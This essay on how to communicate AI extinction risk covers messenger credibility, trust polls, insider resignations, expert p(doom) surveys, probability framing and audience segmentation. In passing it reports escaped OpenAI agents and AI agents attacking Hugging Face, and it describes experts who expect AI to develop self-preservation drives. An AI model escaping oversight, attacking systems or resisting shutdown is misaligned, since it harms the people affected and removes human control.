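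People also rely more on the source when a subject seems remote. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students considered a proposal for a compulsory final exam. The quality of the arguments mattered most when the exam might start the next year, but the expertise of the source mattered more when it was ten years away. Many people see AI catastrophe as a distant problem, so they may pay more attention to who is speaking than to the argument.

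### An admission or an advertisement?

A speaker usually gains credibility by arguing against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 with statements from a convicted criminal. He persuaded few people that prosecutors should have less power, but he was persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

Probability theory gives a reason for this. A warning should change a listener's mind only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the danger is real:

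odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose two people each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hear a chief executive warn about it. One thinks warnings invite regulation and scare off customers, so an executive would give one with a 40% chance if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it were not. That ratio of 8 raises their estimate to 47%. The other thinks warnings are good publicity, and puts the chances at 60% and 50%. Their estimate rises only to 12%, although both heard the same words. (All these numbers are made up.)

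AI executives' warnings about catastrophe can reasonably be seen as credible or as self-serving. Executives know their systems well, and a call for slower development could cost them money. But a product that might end the world also sounds powerful, which attracts investors, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than large companies. Executives who warn of extinction also keep building the technology. They often explain that less careful people would otherwise build it first. They may be sincere, but this explanation also gives them a justification for continuing.

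### Whom Americans say they trust

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust, and only 3% had a lot.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans disbelieve these leaders' warnings, since polls often ask instead whether people trust executives to behave responsibly. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), for instance, 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. Someone could give that answer because they believe AI is dangerous.

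Two polls in 2026 asked about individual executives. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry figures to handle AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a release by an advisory firm, gives ratings from 1,566 registered voters.

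| Executive | Distrust among young adults, August (unwire.hk) | Net rating among voters, May (Veleonis) |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 65% | −3 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | about 75% | −33 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | about 70% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | about 70% | −66 |

Amodei did much better than Altman among voters but slightly worse among young adults. Age may explain the difference, but some people may also be judging an industry rather than a person they know. In a poll of 1,801 people published by Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg.

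People trust independent experts and academics somewhat more than technology companies or government. Fathom (2025) reported that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Trust was much lower in 2022 figures published by SCIMEP (2025), a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. University scientists ranked highest of all the institutions in that survey, with 23% of people mostly or strongly trusting them to keep society's best interest in mind when developing AI, compared with 18% for industry scientists and 9% for Congress.

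Politicians are poorly placed to lead on AI risk. Veleonis found that 83% of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, though 58% wanted more federal regulation. In October, Navigator Research found that slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans to handle AI, but many trusted neither party or were unsure. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trust the government to regulate AI are more likely to support regulation, while people who trust companies are less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that campaigners who call politicians incompetent could weaken support for the laws they want.

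Recent AI polls include little data on trust in military officers or journalists. GovAI (2019) found that Americans most trusted the military and universities to build AI. More general polls suggest the military is still much more trusted than the press. In Gallup's 2025 surveys, 62% had high confidence in the military, while 28% trusted the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. But trust in the military as an institution may not extend to an officer's opinion of AI.

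### The insiders' warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest (become his to keep). Giving up the shares makes it less likely that he was advertising the company. But sincere people can be wrong, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Listeners who heard him called a whistleblower could miss that his warning was a forecast of what competition would do.

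Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the same reply, he gave his estimate of more than 10% and said that current models are not an extinction threat, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon said the same about current models on CNN. Someone who hears only the most alarming sentence from either man could easily think he was talking about today's chatbots.

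Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence goes more clearly against his employer's interest than his 10% estimate does. A high estimate of the danger can make the technology sound impressive, whereas few companies would advertise that they don't know how to control a future product. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually focused on safety, so candour may help its reputation. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

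On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Accepting evaluators is a real commitment, but slowing down would be a much bigger sacrifice for a company. The executives mostly made slowing down conditional on others doing the same, so a sceptic could still call their statements advertising.

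The Straits Times reported that 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That rise could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the change is almost four points if the August poll was about as large as September's. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Distrust of executives was already common in the May and August polls.

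Even a large change would be hard to attribute to Coxon, since Amodei's essay and news about OpenAI's escaped agents reached people around the same time. A poll already under way on 8 September could provide better evidence, because researchers could compare people interviewed just before the resignation with similar people interviewed just after it. This would show only the effect of the first few days.

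### The same message from different messengers

The clearest test on AI concerns its effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. The texts were favourable or unfavourable to AI and came from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist.

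The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that result could easily be chance. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers could rely on scientists' authority either way. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of home heating choices that compared four messengers and found that the choice of messenger made no difference.

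Two other experiments varied whether people thought a message came from a human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* gave 1,601 Americans a message on a policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages changed opinions by about 9.7 points on average on a 100-point scale, and the AI label did not reduce this. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI model that argued against it. The conversation reduced their belief both when the researchers had described the model as an AI tool and when they had described it as a human expert.

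These AI experiments suggest that a good argument can work without an impressive source. But none of them used a speaker whom the audience distrusted or who could profit from the message, so they don't show that Altman and a university scientist would be equally convincing about extinction.

Messengers have had clearer effects in vaccine research, where people already knew which side the speakers were on. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines by Republican politicians, endorsements by Democratic politicians, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsements reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic ones, and 5.7% higher than those who saw the neutral material.

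Experts can also be more persuasive when they share their audience's religion. In another 2021 experiment, James Chu and colleagues showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians a vaccine endorsement from Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health. Participants trusted medical experts more and were more willing to get vaccinated if they also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious.

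Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) tested corrections of misinformation about the scientific consensus on climate change. The corrections worked best when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested a month of online advertisements about climate change in two congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general and a climate scientist who is an evangelical Christian. The campaign raised Republicans' understanding of climate change by several percentage points, but Goldberg's team didn't compare these speakers with others giving the same message.

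These results may not carry over to AI. A survey described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that views of AI science were less divided by party than views of climate science, and a politician's endorsement tells people less when their party has no clear position. If the parties take opposing sides on AI, who delivers the message could matter more.

### Who should speak?

Some communicators favour prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He has expertise and no longer has an employer to promote. But Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, rejects his fears, and a non-expert can't easily judge which of them is right.

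The case for insiders is that they have access to systems and conversations that outsiders don't. Someone who resigns also shows that they take the danger seriously. But people who join an AI company may already expect AI to become extremely powerful, so they are not a random sample of experts. Many voters also don't want political advice from current executives. Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that voters said, by 54% to 15%, that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely.

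Others would rather recruit doctors, clergy, veterans or neighbours, whom people trust for their goodwill. The best evidence for this approach is an experiment by Marcella Alsan and Sarah Eichmeyer on flu vaccination among Black and White American men without a college education. Laypeople from the men's own racial group promoted vaccination more effectively than experts, especially among the men least willing to get vaccinated. However, a layperson recommending a flu vaccine can point to decades of medical evidence, while one warning about AI would be vouching for a forecast that experts dispute.

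*Messages, frames and messengers* argues that people who explain AI safety are largely guessing about such choices, and proposes a research body like Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies how to talk about climate change. Trusted laypeople and insiders could also work together. For example, a pastor who doesn't claim to know whether the forecasts are right could host a discussion and let a researcher answer the technical questions.

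## How should expert disagreement and probabilities be put to the public?

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost certain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. A speaker who quotes only one of them gives a false picture of the field. Quoting a survey is better, but only if the speaker also explains what respondents were asked.

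### What surveys of experts found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks people who have recently published in leading AI venues how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those invited. Grace, who leads the survey, reports in *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, that the median (middle) answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

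AI Impacts published its newest survey results in September 2026, but it had collected the responses in December 2024, long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The median estimate was 10% and the average 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey samples from.

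The average is higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. If five experts answer 0%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the average is about 18%. A campaigner could truthfully quote the average and a sceptic the median.

People who check these figures with a chatbot may get similar ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an experiment that put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. But these models learn from text that includes reports of the surveys, so their answers probably repeat the survey results rather than independently confirm them.

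Researchers at University College London (UCL) got very different results when they asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* UCL counted alignment and control separately, and another 4% mentioned those. The answers were so scattered that even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 11%. These results don't contradict AI Impacts' figures, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misuse, which they may consider certain to happen. UCL's response rate was only 4%, according to Grace.

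Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". The two views are compatible, and if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents held both, since the figures add up to 120%.

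In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. For 18 of the risks, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10%, assuming companies and governments took no extra precautions. Assuming cost-effective precautions, the estimate stayed above 10% for five risks.

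These figures are easy to misreport. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is about as much damage as Hurricane Katrina did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the 10% figure and defines a catastrophe only further down. A careless reader could also treat the 18 risks as independent and calculate an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the same events could cause several of the catastrophes.

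The way they recruited experts may also have raised the estimates. About 20% of the people whose invitations they could track took part, while others volunteered through a public form. Participants rated only the risks in their own fields, and they may take those risks more seriously than other experts do.

### Does the question produce the answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers believe. He thought someone could use almost any answer to such a question to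 support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, so worried researchers had little reason to respond more than others did. Respondents who had thought little about the social impact of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not dominate the survey. It answers Dietterich less well, because all respondents saw much the same wording. Someone who has hardly thought about extinction may choose 5% because ruling it out seems rash.

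Other answers in AI Impacts' surveys show how much wording can matter. In the newest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain a similar gap in the 2023 survey.

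UCL's open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. But they name only the worry that comes to mind first, so the 3% doesn't measure how many think extinction is possible.

### What experts agree on

Experts agree most clearly that the risk deserves more work. In AI Impacts' newest survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, and in Field's survey only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Pillay (2024) overstated this agreement in *TIME* by writing that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research.

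Experts agree much less on how big the risk is or what to do about it. When AI Impacts asked its respondents which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons.

Field describes two camps of experts. One sees AI as a tool that people can switch off and tends to think the risks are overstated. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first camp knew fewer of the basic concepts of AI safety, and Field suggests that explaining them could help. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study these concepts, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching them would make anyone more worried.

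### Why the climate approach transfers poorly

Climate communicators often use consensus messaging, which means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The best-known explanation of how this works is the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015:

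1. People underestimate how many scientists agree, and the message corrects them.
2. They then become surer that climate change is happening, that humans are causing it and that it is worrying.
3. These beliefs make them more supportive of action.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Večkalov and colleagues, measured how 10,527 people responded to a message about this consensus. The message changed their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.12 and their worry by 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action. Some participants also read that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but this had no additional effect.

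Dan Kahan, a law professor who studied how people judge risks, reanalysed the 2015 experiment and argued that the message had no meaningful effect on policy support. Supporters of the model reply that the message affects policy support indirectly, by changing intermediate beliefs. Warren Pearce and colleagues argued in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017) that agreement on a basic fact does little to settle the public dispute, which is mostly about values and policies.

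The model is even less promising for AI. There is no equivalent of the 97%, because most experts agree only that the risk deserves attention. Much of the public seems to accept that already, given its strong support for safety standards. Experts disagree more about the size of the risk, and their median estimate may be lower than the listener's own. Communicators could still correct the belief that no serious researcher is worried, which is one of the reasons Grace gives for running the surveys.

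Only a few small studies have tested messages about expert opinion on AI, and their results conflict. A better test would randomly assign people to read that most AI researchers want more safety research, that half of them see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, or neither statement.

### Words or numbers?

Some experts avoid giving a number. Paul Christiano, for example, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One reader may take this to mean 2% and another 40%, and neither will realise they disagree.

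People can agree on a phrase for a probability and still mean very different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

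The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to avoid confusion by defining its probability terms, so that "very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from its reports. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words.

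Survey answers given in words are hard to interpret for the same reason. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 AI researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. "Plausible" can mean "likely" or "not absurd", so we can't tell from these answers whether experts have become more worried since AI Impacts' survey.

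Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

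That is encouraging, but the ranges in those experiments were narrow and concerned facts that someone could in principle measure. A range from 0% to 99% might sound as if the experts know nothing. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed research on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges usually did no harm, whereas disagreement among experts often reduced trust or belief. AI risk involves deep uncertainty, in which experts disagree on the probability and on how to work it out, so communicators who are honest about it may lose some trust. They should still disclose the disagreement, because an audience that discovers it later may feel misled.

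### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

The numbers in public debate often describe different events. The tournament estimates in this table come from forecasting contests.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' newest survey (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | None | None | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
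| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues (average for AI with dangerous capabilities) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | No extra precautions | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments, as cited by Saeri and colleagues | Over 800 million deaths | 2030 | None stated | 0.01–0.35% |

The Delphi experts' figure is at least 60 times as high as those from the tournaments. Saeri and colleagues point to the stricter definition as one reason. They also note that experts in a subject tend to give higher chances of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

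Journalists can change the time frame of a forecast without noticing. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports that Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, but the summary above the article uses "this decade", which has less than half that time left. The summary also attributes the estimate to "researchers", although the article gives only Hubinger's.

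A forecast's deadline matters because risk accumulates. If the chance of extinction is 10% in every decade, the chance over 75 years is 1 − 0.9⁷·⁵, or about 55%. Two experts could therefore hold the same view even if one said "10%" for the next decade and the other said "55%" for the next 75 years. Their views would differ if one of them expected the danger to fall once people had learned to control AI.

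Assumptions can create the same false disagreement. If only very advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, then:

chance of catastrophe = chance that someone builds such AI × chance of catastrophe if they do

An expert who puts these at 40% and 25% could honestly answer "10%" or "25%", depending on what the questioner meant. An estimate also depends on what the expert thinks governments will do. Someone who expects strict regulation may give a low number, and a listener could mistake that for a reason not to regulate.

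### Can anyone put a number on it?

People are not used to estimating very small chances. For a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Others answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events for comparison, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The percentage format pushed the first estimate up and the examples may have pulled the second down, so neither shows what people believe.

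Experts may have the same difficulty when they answer "5%" to a question they have rarely considered. Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are probably not very reliable and calls them rough estimates.

A high number can be ambiguous too. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that people sometimes say "50%" to mean they have no idea. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss. Without his reasons, a listener can't tell whether that figure is a considered estimate or an admission of ignorance.

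### When an expert's number reassures

Suppose a listener thinks there is an 11% chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable loss of human power, and then hears that experts say 5%. If she gives her own view and the experts' view equal weight, her new estimate is:

0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 5% = 8%

The speaker meant to warn her but has made her less worried. Another listener who started at 1% would raise his estimate to 3%, so the same sentence can raise one person's estimate and lower another's. If the speaker had instead quoted the 18% average from the newest survey, the first listener's estimate would have risen to 14.5%.

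This is only a hypothesis. It could explain why the appeal to experts did so badly in AI Impacts' test of arguments, but so could chance. Researchers could test it without deceiving anyone by randomly assigning each person to read the 5% median from 2023, the 10% median from the newest survey or the 18% average. If the hypothesis is right, people should tend to revise their initial estimates toward the figure they read.

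Communicators who want to inform people shouldn't treat a fall in concern as a failure, since the listener has learned something true. They should choose statistics for how well they describe expert opinion, not how frightening they are. The median and the spread together describe it better than the average alone.

### "5%", "1 in 20" and "95% chance of avoiding it"

These three phrases describe the same chance, but people may react to them differently. Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of becoming violent, but 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would become violent, probably because the count made them picture the violent ones. Other experiments suggest that a chance seems larger when written as "1 in X" than in other forms, although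 Miroslav Sirota and colleagues (2014) concluded that this effect is small.

"1 in 20" might therefore sound more alarming than "5%". But a frequency is easier to interpret for hundreds of psychiatric patients than for a single Earth. Some listeners might ask "one in twenty what?", or think that one person in twenty would die, which would be about 400 million people rather than everyone. A speaker can avoid this by comparing the chance to rolling a twenty-sided die once for the whole world.

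The phrase "95% chance of avoiding it" draws attention to survival. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a higher immediate risk of death. When the statistics gave the share of patients who survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same statistics gave the share who died. The 95% wording would probably reassure people in a similar way, though nobody appears to have compared these three phrases in a message about AI.

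Giving both sides of the number ("a 5% chance that it happens and a 95% chance that it doesn't") is fairer than choosing the wording that has the desired effect, but listeners may still not know whether 5% is a lot. When a reporter asked Grace whether it was good or bad news, she called it "totally bad news", according to IT Brew (2024). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". These are judgements about how much risk people should accept, and a speaker can add one as long as the audience can tell it apart from the estimate.

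### Is a precise number necessary?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that people don't need to agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe before they take the risk seriously. He starts from the risk-management principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk of a serious accident is around 1 in 10 million per flight. Price thinks people should accept no higher risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. By this standard, it hardly matters whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 0.5%, since even 0.5% is 50,000 times too high.

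Price also answers the objection that nobody has solid data for such an estimate. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either, but their rough estimate was much closer to the eventual rate of two shuttles lost in 135 missions. But they knew the machine they were judging, whereas AI researchers are estimating the risk from systems that don't exist yet.

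Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

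Grace replies that governments are guessing anyway, because a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on some view of the danger. Stating the guess at least lets others challenge it. This is a good reason to publish rough estimates, but not to report them without their uncertainty.

Price also faces the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which anyone could demand anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He answers that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. But this reply relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so his argument depends on at least a rough number after all. The argument also shows only that the risk deserves attention and study. Choosing between a pause, safety tests and a treaty requires weighing how much each would reduce the danger against its drawbacks, which again depends on the size of the risk.

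A speaker who is asked how likely an AI catastrophe is could answer: "Nobody can calculate that. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, about half said there was at least a 10% chance that AI would one day wipe us out or permanently take away our power, and the rest said it was lower. Most of the people invited didn't answer. I think even 1% would be far too high a risk."

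## Should messages be tailored to political and moral outlooks?

A speaker can give everyone the same honest estimate of the risk and still offer different people different reasons to care about it. Many campaigners recommend this because they think conservatives and progressives need different arguments. The evidence for tailoring is weaker than its popularity implies, and the history of the climate change debate suggests that the party people associate with a cause may matter more than the argument they hear.

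### Sorting an audience into groups

Audience segmentation means dividing the public into like-minded groups so that a campaign can decide whom to address and how. The best-known example is *Global Warming's Six Americas*, which Edward Maibach, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues based on a 2008 survey of 2,164 American adults. They used a statistical model to sort people by their answers to 36 questions about climate beliefs, behaviour and policy preferences. The six groups were the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. The Dismissive made up only 7% of adults, and a campaign that spent its time arguing with them was neglecting the 31% who were Cautious or Disengaged.

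Britain Talks Climate, a 2020 toolkit from the charity Climate Outreach, sorts people by their general values instead. Its original study covered 10,385 people and used seven groups, including Progressive Activists, Backbone Conservatives and Loyal Nationals. Since the groups don't depend on people's views on climate, researchers could ask the same groups about AI, though people who share general values may still disagree about it.

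### Seismic's twenty segments

The Seismic Foundation built a segmentation for AI from its June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the method:

1. Respondents answered fifteen questions by placing themselves on a scale between two opposing statements.
2. Principal component analysis combined answers that tend to go together into new scores. For example, several questions about AI and the economy might become one score. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.
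3. A Gaussian mixture model treated respondents as points in several overlapping clouds and estimated each person's probability of belonging to each cloud.
4. The analysts used twenty clouds and assigned each person to the most probable one.

They chose the number twenty with the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = *k* log *n* − 2 log *L*

Here *L* measures how well the model fits the data, *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower value is better, so an extra segment must improve the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity.

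Seismic then picked out five segments that combined concern about AI, or a job exposed to it, with a tendency to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues focus on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, often protest and use AI eagerly. They are more willing than average to let AI manage their money or mentor their children, but twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. They are the segment most likely to think there is too little regulation of AI (60%).

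The method leaves a lot to the analysts' judgement. They wrote the fifteen questions to be polarising, and different questions would have produced different groups. They also gave Poland the same weight as the United States, although Poland has far fewer people. The formula can't show that twenty distinct kinds of people exist, because a mixture model may use several clouds to describe one large group with an irregular shape. Assigning each person to a single segment also hides uncertain cases, such as someone with a 40% chance of belonging to that segment and a 35% chance of belonging to another.

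Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments the easiest to mobilise, but they base that prediction on what people said about their concerns and habits. Seismic hasn't shown that a message written for World Guardians moves them more than a general one would.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. It draws on research by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who found that liberals base moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. People rarely reframe their arguments unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to conservative values.

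A matched pair of messages about AI could both begin, "Some leading researchers fear that companies will build AI systems nobody can control." They could both end, "Congress should require independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI." Only the middle sentence would differ:

- **Fairness:** "It isn't fair for a few companies to gamble with the lives of people who had no say."
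- **Security and tradition:** "Such a system could threaten our country, our families and the way of life that earlier generations handed down to us."

If the two messages differed in their facts or proposed policy, researchers couldn't tell whether the values caused a difference in response.

Early results for tailored messages were impressive. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer reported that a message appealing to purity, by describing pollution as contamination, largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer (2023) found that a hypothetical candidate with progressive economic policies won more support when he justified them with patriotism, family and tradition.

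Reframing failed in two tests about AI. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) tried to make conservatives more favourable to AI in healthcare, so they tested arguments for AI rather than warnings about it. They gave each of 400 Americans one of two texts. One said that AI would ensure fairer access to care, and the other appealed to purity by saying that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people.

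| Average support for AI in healthcare | Fairness text | Purity text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 | −0.83 |
| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 | +0.25 |

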